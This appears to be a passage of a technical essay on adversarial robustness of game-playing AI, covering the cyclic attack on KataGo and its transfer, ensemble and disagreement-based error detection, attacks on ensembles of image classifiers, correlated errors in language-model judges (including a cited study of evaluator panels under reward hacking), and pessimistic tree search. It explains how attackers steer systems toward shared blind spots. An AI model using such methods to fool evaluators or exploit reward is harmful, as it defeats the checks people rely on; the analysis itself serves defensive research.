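
The spread between the networks overstates the error variance of their average fivefold when their errors are independent, but understates it more than fourfold when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Adding more networks would hardly help at that correlation, because the average's error variance cannot fall below 80 per cent of a single network's.

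Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive both quantities for panels of language models that grade answers. They divide the spread by M instead of M − 1, which gives 16 per cent instead of 20. They also prove that no calculation on the members' scores can reveal a shared error. If the true value of a position were 0.30 lower and every member's error 0.30 higher, the scores would be the same. Finding the error requires another source of truth, such as the result of a finished game.

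A larger panel of evaluators can make the average judgement look more accurate than it is. In an example from *Decision System Engineering* (2026), twelve evaluators have biases with a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their judgements cuts the random noise to 29 per cent of a single evaluator's, but reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 evaluators with independent biases would.

A developer who knew r could scale the spread up to match the real error. But r is an average over many positions. Five networks might have a correlation of 0.5 in ordinary games and close to 1 when there is a ring on the board. The correction for ordinary games is to multiply the spread by 1.2, but with a ring on the board the spread is near zero and stays near zero after multiplying. Disagreement therefore understates the error most in positions where the networks make the same mistakes, and an attacker has good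 reason to steer the game toward those positions.

### Transfer between Go programs

The cyclic attack gives some idea of how much separately trained Go programs have in common. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker only against KataGo, then played it against two other superhuman programs. Tseng and colleagues later tried it on their vision-transformer program.

| Opponent | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
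|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | up to 40,000 visits | 6.1% (8 of 132 games) |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 visits | 3.5% (5 of 142 games) |
| Vision transformer | 512 visits | 2.5% |

The differences between these rates are too small to rank the programs. All three are far below the attacker's 97 per cent against KataGo, but they are still surprising because the attacker loses to amateurs, while even the best humans almost never beat Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo.

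People who learned the strategy did much better. Kellin Pelrine beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 visits per move, and beat the vision-transformer program at 65,536 visits in a game shown on the researchers' page *Vision transformer*. Other players have beaten ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. Wang and colleagues say that human experts can consistently beat many superhuman programs, but the only win rate they give is 14 games out of 15 against a version of KataGo. The evidence doesn't show how often people can beat the other programs.

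The trained attacker probably does worse than people because its search uses KataGo's network to predict the opponent's moves, so it often mispredicts Leela Zero's. A person can watch how the opponent replies and adjust the plan. Further training also adapts the attacker to its opponent. After Tseng and colleagues trained it further against the vision-transformer program, the attacker won 78 per cent of games, even though the program was now using 128 times as much search.

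Even two versions of KataGo have partly different weaknesses. Wang and colleagues trained one attacker against an early version and another against a later, stronger one. Each did better against the version it had trained against.

The low automatic transfer suggests that an ensemble of different programs would often defeat an attacker trained against just one of them. It doesn't show that the other programs evaluate rings correctly, because many of the attacker's attempts may fail before it gets its opponent to build a ring.

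The success of human players is a stronger reason to doubt that an ensemble would help. It suggests that the same kind of position misleads all these programs. If so, their value networks would tend to agree on a wrong score once the ring was there. More direct evidence comes from the vision-transformer program, which misjudges rings even on an 11 × 11 board. Tseng and colleagues also mention that another group tested a hybrid of the convolutional and transformer designs on ring positions and found it more robust but still vulnerable.

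An attacker trained against the whole ensemble would need rings that fool enough members at once. There should be fewer of those than rings that fool one particular member, so finding the attack would probably take more computation. It is hard to estimate how much more from games against single programs.

### Attacks on ensembles of image classifiers

Research on image classifiers gives a more direct answer, at least for attackers with full access. An adversarial example is an image with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a classifier mislabel it. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) examines whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. The attacker in the paper knows the defence and designs each image to beat it.

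In one experiment, they ran three detectors side by side and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. One detector examined the image itself, another the inner layers of the classifier, and the third checked whether the activity in the classifier's last hidden layer was unusual. He and colleagues first built images to fool one detector and tried them on the others:

| Images built to fool | Also fool the image detector | Also fool the inner-layer detector | Also fool the last-layer detector |
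|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Last-layer detector | 21% | 18% | – |

They then attacked all three detectors at once, treating them as a single detector whose alarm score is the highest of the three. Fooling an undefended classifier took an average change of 0.11, measured as the distance between the original and altered images with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. With all three detectors running, it took 0.18, still too small to see. Images built against the last-layer detector alone usually failed against the others, but this gave little protection once the attacker could optimise against all of them. Low transfer of attacks between Go programs may give equally little protection.

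Another defence was designed so that no altered image could fool every member at once. It combined a general classifier for handwritten digits with specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits, and treated disagreement as a sign of an attack. He et al. found a change that fooled the ensemble for every image they tried. The general classifier and all the relevant specialists agreed on the wrong digit, so the ensemble was as confident as it could be. The changes had to be 81 per cent larger than for a single classifier, but were still small.

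So the ensembles made attacks somewhat harder but didn't stop them. Go attackers face a harder task in some respects, because they can't read the network's weights and the opponent's moves also influence which positions arise. But they don't have to keep their changes small, and they can choose strange-looking positions.

### Correlated errors among language models

Researchers can measure shared errors directly when they know the right answers, and several groups did so for language models in 2025 and 2026. Their figures don't apply to value networks, because language models learn from overlapping collections of text while each Go program learns from games it generates itself, but some of the patterns might.

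*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If value networks follow the same pattern, an ensemble of the best ones may make less varied mistakes than an ensemble of mediocre ones.

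*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, close to the 0.8 used above. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Part of any such correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen counts as an error for every forecaster.

Agreement still carries some information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority verdict was right 72 per cent of the time. Unanimous verdicts were right 91 per cent of the time, but would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time if the models' errors were independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent errors. Kohli counts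 a model as wrong when it disagrees with the majority of 100 human annotators, and deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed, so some of these errors are matters of opinion.

Kohli calculated that the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and that adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise this above 2.6. Such figures come from correlations between pairs of judges, which don't determine how often all the judges are wrong at once. Suppose three evaluators each misjudge 100 positions out of 1,000, and each pair has 20 mistakes in common. If all three pairs share the same 20 mistakes, the whole ensemble fails on 20 positions. If each pair shares a separate set of 20, all three never misjudge the same position, even though the pairwise correlations are identical.

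Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on a set of mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems, more than twice the 2.1 to 2.3 per cent that the pairwise correlations predicted. That 5.2 per cent is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Chen also found that a varied ensemble beats one with highly correlated errors when the members are equally good, so variety still helps on ordinary questions.

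Lowering the correlation may still do little about shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In one of their comparisons, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. In another, that share rose slightly. The formula helps to explain why. If each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the shared mistakes from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15 per cent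 cuts them to 6.8 per cent. A more accurate second network may therefore be a better addition to an ensemble than a less accurate one from a different family.

### Training the members to differ

Developers can make an ensemble more varied by giving its members different training data, architectures or objectives. The vision-transformer program suggests that a different architecture is not enough if the training games still come from self-play.

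In *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023), DeepMind changed the objective for some players in chess. Ten versions of AlphaZero share one network, which receives a label identifying the player. One player tries only to win. The other nine also get a reward for placing their pieces differently, on average, from the most similar other player. This extra reward falls to zero at a set distance, so that players don't play worse just to be different.

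The players developed different styles. Some castled earlier, one tended to develop its bishop on the flank, and they chose different moves in well-known openings. The player that tried only to win was about 30 Elo points stronger than an ordinary AlphaZero with the same training budget. Choosing the best player for each opening, based on results in other games from that opening, raised the advantage to 50 points.

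Zahavy and colleagues also tested the team on puzzles that are hard for chess programs. Each player searched the position separately, and a rule then picked one player's answer. On a set collected by computer chess enthusiasts, the team solved 9 percentage points more than its best single player. On the other four sets, the team's result ranged from 0.6 points worse than its best single player to 1.7 points better.

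The team would have scored much higher if a puzzle had counted as solved whenever any player found the answer, but picking the right player was hard. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same difficulty with 15 language models answering legal questions. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. But a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, because the models that failed usually chose the same wrong answer.

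The puzzles also show how to repair a blind spot. One set contains 53 positions, including fortresses, where one side has a large advantage in pieces but can't break through. AlphaZero often predicts a win in these positions when the correct result is a draw. Zahavy and colleagues retrained it with some self-play games starting from them, without giving it the solutions.

| Starting positions added to self-play | Puzzles solved |
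|---|---|
| None | 3.6% |
| The test positions themselves | 96.2% |
| Other positions from the same set | 88.2% |
| A single position, with a different one as the test | 11.8% |

These figures are for a smaller training setup, where choosing among the diverse players added 2.9 points on this set. With the full setup, it added nothing. The team did solve two notoriously difficult positions, so diversity corrected some of the shared mistakes, but training on relevant positions helped far more.

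This may be because a player can earn the reward by castling later or moving different pawns, without reaching a fortress. The players also share most of their network, so they are more likely to misjudge the same positions. A similar reward in Go could produce ten players that open differently but all misjudge rings.

Wang and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might discover the cyclic attack. Zahavy and colleagues used a method of this type to match players with opponents and found it no better than simpler methods on their chess puzzles. They think this may be because chess is largely transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A usually beats C. Go is not transitive when the cyclic attacker is included, because the attacker beats KataGo, which beats strong amateurs, who beat the attacker. The method may therefore help more in Go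 than the chess result suggests.

A developer who already knows about rings could train one of the networks on them. If four networks scored a position at 0.95 and the ring-trained one scored it at 0.10, the standard deviation would be 0.38, a clear warning. But this covers only the faults the developer has thought of, and perhaps not every version of those. Attackers have beaten KataGo networks trained on rings by building rings of a different shape.

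## What changes when a search plans for the low end of its estimates?

A program that can estimate the error in each score can plan for the low end of the range instead of the middle. Suppose move A scores 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and move B scores 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score leaves A with 0.58 and B with 0.56, so the program plays A even though B scored higher. These reduced scores are called lower confidence bounds. The developer chooses how many standard deviations, k, to subtract, and in this example the program switches to A once k exceeds 0.75.

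Caution lowers the average result even when the uncertainties are right. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, B is the better move 72 per cent of the time, and a program that plays A gives up 0.06 on average. The argument for A is that the error in B's score may not be random, because an opponent can look for positions that the program overrates.

### Exploring, backing up and playing

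Uncertainty can affect which move a search examines next, which value it passes up the tree, and which move it finally plays.

Optimism is useful for choosing which move to explore. Adding one deviation gives A 0.62 and B 0.76, so the program examines B. If B's true value is 0.70, more search might bring its estimate to 0.70 ± 0.02, and B would then score higher than A even after subtracting one deviation. If its true value is 0.55, the program has wasted a few visits. A program that explored pessimistically would keep examining A, whose estimate is already precise, and might never search B enough to show that it was better.

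Pessimism suits the final choice of which move to play, because further search can't undo a move once the program has played it. A program that played the move with the highest upper bound could choose a move partly because its estimate was so uncertain. With many moves to choose from, this rule makes the optimizer's curse worse, because it favours the moves with the largest errors.

The two can also get mixed up in less obvious ways. MCTS normally plays the move with the most visits, so if optimism leads the search to visit uncertain moves more often, it also makes the program more likely to play them. If the program adds the exploration bonus to the value it backs up, the position above B appears to be worth 0.76, and the search spends visits there that should go to better parts of the tree.

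Coulom pointed out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that the search should find a good move at the root but estimate values accurately further down. If two moves at the root have equally noisy results, the best way to find out which is better is to examine both equally often, whatever their current scores. Further down, the better move should get more visits because its value matters more to the position above.

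### Four backup rules

Coulom was the first to measure and tune the backup in MCTS. His program Crazy Stone played 9 × 9 Go and scored leaves by playing random games to the end. He took 1,500 positions from its games against itself and compared several backup rules at increasing numbers of simulations. The table gives the root-mean-square error in points of Go score.

| Simulations | Average | Maximum | Mix of the two |
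|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.4 | 41.7 | 5.3 |
| 1,024 | 6.3 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| 8,192 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 65,536 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 262,144 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Averaging underestimates values because it includes moves the program would not play, while taking the maximum overestimates them because of the optimizer's curse, by 37 points on average after 128 simulations. The mix starts close to the average and moves towards the value of the best or most-visited move as the results become more reliable. Its advantage may be somewhat overstated, since Coulom calculated the "true" values using the mix itself, with twice as many simulations. Feldman and Domshlak, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, later analysed how the planning problem affects the merits of averaging and of backing up the best move, and found that worst-case guarantees do not reflect important differences.

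Coulom wanted accurate values rather than cautious ones, but the same step in the search can hold a cautious rule. When the program is to move, let move a have n visits, an average value q and an uncertainty σ, and let Z be the distribution of values it might really have. Four possible backups are

$$V_{\text{mean}}=\frac{\sum_a n_a q_a}{\sum_a n_a},\qquad V_{\text{max}}=\max_a q_a$$

$$V_{\text{LCB}}=\max_a\,(q_a-k\sigma_a),\qquad V_{\text{CVaR}}=\max_a\,\text{CVaR}_\tau(Z_a)$$

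The last uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction τ of possible values:

$$\text{CVaR}_\tau(Z)=\frac1\tau\int_0^\tau F_Z^{-1}(u)\,du$$

where F⁻¹(u) is the value that Z falls below with probability u. If ten networks score a move and τ is 0.2, CVaR is the average of the two lowest scores. With τ = 1 it is the ordinary mean.

The two cautious rules can give different results. Suppose all ten networks score a move at 0.50, and then one network's score rises to 1.00. The mean rises to 0.55, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.15, so the lower confidence bound falls from 0.50 to 0.40. CVaR stays at 0.50 because it depends only on the lowest scores.

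A program also has to avoid subtracting the same uncertainty repeatedly. If a leaf has an uncertainty of 0.02 and the program subtracts that at each of five levels, the leaf's score drops by 0.10 on its way to the root. The program can prevent this by storing the score and its uncertainty separately, as Epistemic MCTS does, and subtracting only once, when it chooses a move.

### When the opponent is to move

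At the opponent's turn, the program should still subtract its own uncertainty, and then assume the reply that leaves it worst off:

$$V=\min_c\,(q_c-k\sigma_c)$$

Suppose the opponent has two replies, which leave the program with values of 0.60 ± 0.02 and 0.66 ± 0.10. With k = 1, the low ends are 0.58 and 0.56, and the cautious value is the lower of the two, 0.56.

This is easy to get wrong because many programs store each score from the point of view of the side to move. The opponent's scores for the two replies are then 0.40 ± 0.02 and 0.34 ± 0.10. Subtracting one deviation gives 0.38 and 0.24, so the opponent appears to prefer the first reply, and the program's own score becomes 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, higher than the 0.60 from plain minimax. This calculation treats the opponent as cautious about the same uncertain positions, but an attacker may know exactly how they turn out.

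Exploration at the opponent's turn should also favour replies that might be very bad for the program. The low end of the range therefore guides both exploration and backup there, while at the program's own turn exploration uses the high end and backup the low end. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) uses this arrangement in a tree with separate layers for the program, an adversary and chance. Its search follows upper bounds at the program's turn and lower bounds at the adversary's.

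### Confident mistakes

Now suppose B scores 0.95 ± 0.01 although its true value is 0.10. After subtracting one deviation, B scores 0.94 and A scores 0.58, so the program plays B. Subtracting more doesn't help, because A has the larger uncertainty and falls further behind. B leads by 0.35 with nothing subtracted, by 0.36 with one deviation and by 0.40 with five. Adding a fixed safety margin to every uncertainty lowers both scores equally, so the program still plays B.

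Caution can even cause such a mistake. If A had scored 0.97 ± 0.10, an ordinary program would have played it, but a program that subtracts one deviation would compare 0.87 with 0.94 and play B. An attacker who knows about the subtraction can therefore look for positions where the evaluator gives a bad move a high score with a small deviation and gives the good moves large deviations.

### Risk-averse tree search

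Most research on cautious MCTS deals with actions whose results are random and sometimes disastrous, rather than with errors in the search's own evaluations. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2022) give the program a utility function that scores how good each possible total reward is. A square-root function, for example, is risk-averse because each extra point of reward adds less utility than the one before.

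The program has to apply this function to the total reward, including what it has already collected. Suppose it can take 50 points for certain or an even chance of 110 or nothing. Starting from zero, the certain 50 has a utility of 7.1 and the gamble 5.2. With 1,000 points already collected, the utilities are 32.40 and 32.47, so the gamble is slightly better. A search that considered only future rewards would choose the certain 50 in both cases.

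Hayes and colleagues built two versions. The first explores with the usual bonus for rarely visited moves. The second keeps many running averages of each move's utility and flips a coin to decide whether each average includes a new result, so the averages differ more when there are few results. During the search, it picks one average at random for each move and selects the move whose average is highest. The second version did better with both a risk-averse and a risk-seeking utility function. The test compared only these two versions, so it doesn't show how much caution improved on an ordinary search.

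CVaR is harder to use in a tree. Ordinary planning works backwards, using the Bellman equation to calculate the values of earlier positions from those of later ones. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that this approach fails for CVaR. Suppose there are two steps, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of a failure that loses 1 point. Over the whole run, the worst tenth of outcomes consists of the 1 per cent with two failures and another 9 per cent with one, so the average loss is 1.1 points. Applying the same rule separately at each step gives a loss of 1 point each time and a total of 2, as if both failures were certain. Researchers call the first figure static CVaR and the second nested CVaR.

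Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, avoid the problem with a different measure of a random cost C:

$$\text{ERM}_\beta(C)=\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\beta C}\right]$$

A search can calculate this entropic risk step by step. The risk approaches the average cost as β approaches 0 and the worst possible cost as β grows. A cost that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropic risk of 0.62 when β is 1 and 0.97 when β is 25. Santos and colleagues proved that their search converges to the lowest achievable entropic risk, though more slowly for large β.

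The search was tested on a simulated grocery-packing robot, which can crush or spill items. Over 500 episodes, accidents fell from 40 with β = 1 to 7 with β = 25. An adaptation of the search by Hayes and colleagues had 40 and 5 accidents, respectively, so the version with a proof was no safer in this test.

A program can also set a limit on risk. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) describes a search that maximises the average reward while keeping the CVaR of a separate cost below a threshold. The search subtracts a penalty for risky moves, raises the penalty when the estimated cost exceeds the threshold, and lowers it otherwise.

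Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, keep exploration, backup and final choice clearly apart. Each move in the tree stores a distribution of results instead of an average. To explore, the program draws a random distribution consistent with the results so far and visits the move with the highest

$$\text{CVaR}_\tau(\text{sampled distribution})+C\,\frac{T^{1/4}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

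where n is the number of visits to the move, T the visits to all moves from that position, and C a constant. The second term is the optimistic one. The backup leaves it out and averages the CVaR of each move, weighted by visits. The final choice is the move with the highest CVaR, again without the bonus.

Trinh and colleagues tested two versions. CATSO sorts results into a grid of values, while PATSO stores the results themselves and merges close ones when storage is full. The table compares the average number of disasters in 200 evaluation runs for each version with that for UCT, which maximises the average result.

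| Test | Disaster | UCT | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | losing the gamble | 119.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Road network | highest travel cost | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Cliff path | falling | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Betting | bankruptcy | 21.1 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Guarded maze | severe penalty | 61.7 | 1.3 | 0 |

The cautious searches avoided most disasters, apart from CATSO on the road network, but they could give up a lot of average reward to do so. In the treasure test, the gamble gains 500 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 10, for an average gain of 194, but both cautious searches took a guaranteed reward of 2. Whether that is sensible depends on how much a loss of 10 matters.

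### Bad luck and ignorance

The programs in these tests plan with a correct simulator, so they are avoiding bad luck rather than evaluator errors. Trinh and colleagues say that neural evaluators would need further analysis because their errors would interact with the risk estimates.

Chess and Go involve no chance. Even in a game with dice, aversion to bad luck can't reverse the choice between two moves if the only results are a win and a loss. Any sensible utility function is higher for a win than for a loss, so expected utility always rises with the chance of winning. CVaR can't reverse the choice either, but it can give two moves the same value when one wins more often. If τ is 0.1, moves that win 60 and 85 per cent of the time both get a value of 0, because the worst tenth of outcomes are all losses. If draws are possible, a risk-averse program may choose a guaranteed draw over a gamble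 that wins 60 per cent of the time and otherwise loses.

A search that is averse to ignorance needs a distribution over a position's true value, such as the scores of an ensemble. The spread of leaf scores beneath a move is a poor substitute, since some of those leaves score badly only because the program made a poor move on the way there. A backup that used the worst tenth of leaves would penalise positions for mistakes the program can avoid.

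Rigter and colleagues cover both kinds of aversion by planning over many possible models of the environment. A bad outcome can then come from chance within a model or from an unfavorable model being the true one. But the set has to include a model close to the truth.

### Caution as defence against a limited adversary

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that avoiding bad luck and guarding against a faulty model can be the same problem. Imagine an adversary who can change the probability of each step by multiplying it by a factor δ. The probabilities must still add up to 1, and along any path the product of the factors may not exceed a budget η. Then, for a total cost C,

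$$\text{CVaR}_{1/\eta}(C)=\max_{\delta_1\cdots\delta_T\le\eta}\mathbb{E}_\delta[C]$$

Here CVaR is the average of the highest costs, which are the worst outcomes. Planning for the worst tenth of outcomes is equivalent to planning for the average outcome against an adversary with a budget of 10.

In the two-step example, the adversary can make the first failure certain by multiplying its probability of 0.1 by 10. That uses the whole budget, so the second failure keeps its probability of 0.1. The expected cost is 1.1, the same as the static CVaR. If the adversary got a new budget of 10 at each step, it could make both failures certain, and the cost would be 2, the nested CVaR.

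A new budget at each step gives a robust Markov decision process. In this kind of model, the planner specifies a set U of plausible probabilities for each action and assumes the worst of them every time:

$$V(s)=\max_a\min_{P\in U(s,a)}\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[r+\gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor. Because the adversary's choices at different steps don't affect each other, the planner can work backwards as usual. Chow and colleagues consider this very conservative, since the worst can happen at every step. Their own method spreads one budget over the whole path. It keeps track of how much remains by treating the current tail fraction as part of the state, which makes CVaR planning possible with a modified Bellman equation.

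Caution gives only limited protection against a real opponent, because the adversary in the equivalence theorem can only multiply probabilities. With a budget of 10, it can raise a one-in-a-million event to one in 100,000. If the program gives a misjudged position a one-in-a-million chance and an opponent reaches it in every game, the opponent has multiplied its probability by a million. To allow for that, the program would have to plan for the worst millionth of outcomes, and nearly every move would look lost. If the program gives an event a probability of zero, no budget is large enough, because any multiple of zero is still zero.

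The same limit applies to an ensemble. With ten equally trusted networks and a budget of 10, the adversary can put all the weight on the network with the lowest score, but it cannot go below that score. If all ten networks overrate a ring, the cautious value is also too high.

### What the guarantees for pessimism require

The strongest theoretical support for planning with lower bounds comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything new. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) studies a planner that subtracts an uncertainty penalty Γ at every step. The penalty is the usual exploration bonus with its sign reversed, because a program that can't explore gains nothing from choosing an action to learn about it.

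To see why the penalty helps, suppose one action has a true value of 0.50, twenty others have a true value of 0, and every trial has random noise with standard deviation 1. The records contain 400 trials of the good action and one of each of the others. The standard deviation of the error in the good action's average is 0.05, but the best of the twenty single trials will be about 1.87 on average, so a planner that picks the highest average usually picks a worthless action. Subtracting two standard deviations of each average's error gives the good action about 0.40 and the best of the others about −0.13. The planner still picks a worthless action about 15 per cent of the time, because the largest of twenty errors often exceeds two standard deviations. Subtracting three reduces this to below 1 per cent.

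The guarantee therefore requires the penalty to cover the errors of all actions in all states at once, with high probability. For a single choice, the proof is short. Let μ be an action's true value, q its estimate, a\* the best action and â the one with the highest lower bound. If every error is at most Γ, then

$$\mu(\hat a)\ \ge\ q(\hat a)-\Gamma(\hat a)\ \ge\ q(a^*)-\Gamma(a^*)\ \ge\ \mu(a^*)-2\Gamma(a^*)$$

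The first and last steps hold because the errors are within their limits, and the middle one because the planner chose â. So the planner loses at most twice the uncertainty of the best action, however little it knows about the others. For a plan with H steps, Jin and colleagues prove that

$$\text{loss}\le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\bigl[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\bigr]$$

where the average is over the states and actions that the best plan, π\*, would meet. If that plan has ten steps with an uncertainty of 0.01 each, the loss is at most 0.20.

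The records have to cover the best plan, but not every possible action. If they cover the best plan, and rewards and probabilities are linear in known features, the bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded runs. Jin and colleagues show that no method can do much better in such models. If the records barely cover the best plan, its uncertainty is large and the guarantee is weak.

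The proof fails for the confident mistake described earlier. When B scores 0.95 ± 0.01 and is really worth 0.10, its error is 85 times the stated uncertainty, so the first inequality is false. Pessimism protects the program only if its error limits hold for the move it chooses, and an attacker tries to make those limits fail.

Jin and colleagues also assume that the records come from the environment in which the plan will run. For a Go program, that environment includes the opponent. KataGo's training records come from games against itself, and the cyclic attacker plays very differently. A similar guarantee for Go would need accurate error limits for every position an opponent could force, including those with vulnerable rings.

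## Can disagreement between a program's own judgements reveal that it is being misled?

A program like KataGo judges each position several times. The network suggests a move and estimates the chance of winning. The search then produces its own move and estimate, which can change as it continues. If these judgements conflict, at least one of them is probably wrong. The program could treat such conflicts as a warning, which would not require training a second network.

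### Measuring disagreement

The policy prior and the search can prefer different moves. Let p be a move's prior and π its share of the visits. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D(\pi\,\|\,p)=\sum_m \pi_m\ln\frac{\pi_m}{p_m}$$

which is 0 when they match. In the first section's table of three moves, the priors were 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02 and the visits 80, 19 and 1, so the divergence is 0.09. If the visits had instead been 10, 5 and 85, it would be 2.9.

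The network's value for a position can also differ from the average value that the search finds beneath it. KataGo's bias correction already calculates this difference as the error u(n) − s(n).

Finally, the search can change its verdict as it continues. Lan, Tsai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Stop*, give a definition that ignores switches between equally good moves. Let a(n) be the move the program would play after n visits, and let Q be the value of a move at the end of a full search of N visits. The verdict is still uncertain at n if, for some n′ between n and N,

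$$Q(a(N))-Q(a(n'))\ge\varepsilon$$

where ε is a small tolerance. With N set to 6,400, more than 62 per cent of positions in 19 × 19 Go needed only one visit to reach the final choice.

Lan and colleagues trained networks to predict whether the verdict would change. One takes as input how visits and values have shifted during the latest half of the search. In NoGo, a relative of Go in which captures are illegal, the program stopped early when the verdict looked settled and could search for up to 4,000 visits when it didn't. It won 61 per cent of games against a version that always used 1,600 visits, with about the same amount of search on average. So predicting a change of verdict helps identify where more search is useful, at least in ordinary play.

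### Training on surprising positions

KataGo uses disagreement between its prior and its search to choose its training data. Its method, policy surprise weighting, gives every fully searched position in a game a weight of 0.5, then divides the same total weight again among the positions in proportion to the divergence between prior and search. If four positions have divergences of 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.8, their weights are 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 2.3. KataGo writes the last position into the training data twice, with a 30 per cent chance of a third copy. According to KataGo's documentation, this method is one of the larger improvements in its training.

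The search can disagree with the prior about the best move only if it finds a better one. The documentation shows a position where an older network gave the correct move a prior of only 0.008 per cent. If the search never visits such a move, the prior and the search can agree on a wrong one. During training, KataGo therefore adds random noise to the prior at the root and directs part of it towards moves whose prior is low but still higher than that of most legal moves. No controlled test has confirmed that directing the noise in this way helps.

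Cheng, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training*, use results instead of moves. Their label change rate describes how often independent games from the same position end differently. If a player wins a fraction r of such games, two of them have different results with probability

$$2r(1-r)$$

This is 50 per cent when r is 0.5, and 2 per cent when r is 0.99. The program starts extra games from positions with a high rate, playing moves that the search ranked just below its first choice. These moves are good candidates because when a deeper search changed the best move, the new best move was one of the top three runners-up 79 per cent of the time. The method improved sample efficiency by 58.5 per cent early in training on 9 × 9 Go and by 47.3 per cent late in training on 19 × 19 Go.

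In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai (2026) trains a network to find positions where the evaluation differs most from the game's actual result, and starts training games from those positions.

Both methods compare evaluations with finished games, which is a better check than comparing one part of the program with another. But the program plays those games against itself. If both sides ignore a vulnerable ring, the side that owns it will usually win, so the label change rate will be low and the evaluation will look correct.

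### Good moves with wrong values

A program can play perfectly while its judgements contradict each other. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on games small enough to check against perfect play. In tic-tac-toe it soon stopped making losing moves, but its value network still rated some winning positions as losses, sometimes with high confidence. The errors were largest in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited in training. In many of these positions the policy still chose the winning move, and search kept the value error from showing in the program's play.

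To measure the conflict, Grupen and colleagues turn the values v of the positions after each move into probabilities,

$$\pi^v_m=\frac{e^{v_m}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

and calculate the divergence of the program's move probabilities from these. Suppose there are two moves and the program always plays the first. If the value network scores the first as a win (+1) and the second as a loss (−1), the divergence is 0.13. If it scores them the other way round, the divergence is 2.13.

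The divergence isn't zero even when both judgements are perfect, because values between −1 and +1 can't produce a probability of 1. With one winning move and nine losing ones, a perfect policy and perfect values have a divergence of 0.80. An alarm would have to allow for this effect, which may also be why a version of AlphaZero trained from random starting positions had very accurate values but a high divergence.

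The proposed remedy changes training in two ways. The program sometimes picks its move using only the value network. It also adds rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copies of positions to its training data, choosing for each position the copy whose value differs most from the original's. The table shows the results on endgame positions that ordinary AlphaZero misjudged, which Grupen and colleagues found by making AlphaZero play its least favoured moves. The value error is squared, so its maximum is 4.

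| Game | Measure | AlphaZero | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe | Value error | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe | Divergence | 1.41 | 0.33 |
| Connect Four | Value error | 2.36 | 1.29 |
| Connect Four | Divergence | 0.98 | 0.43 |

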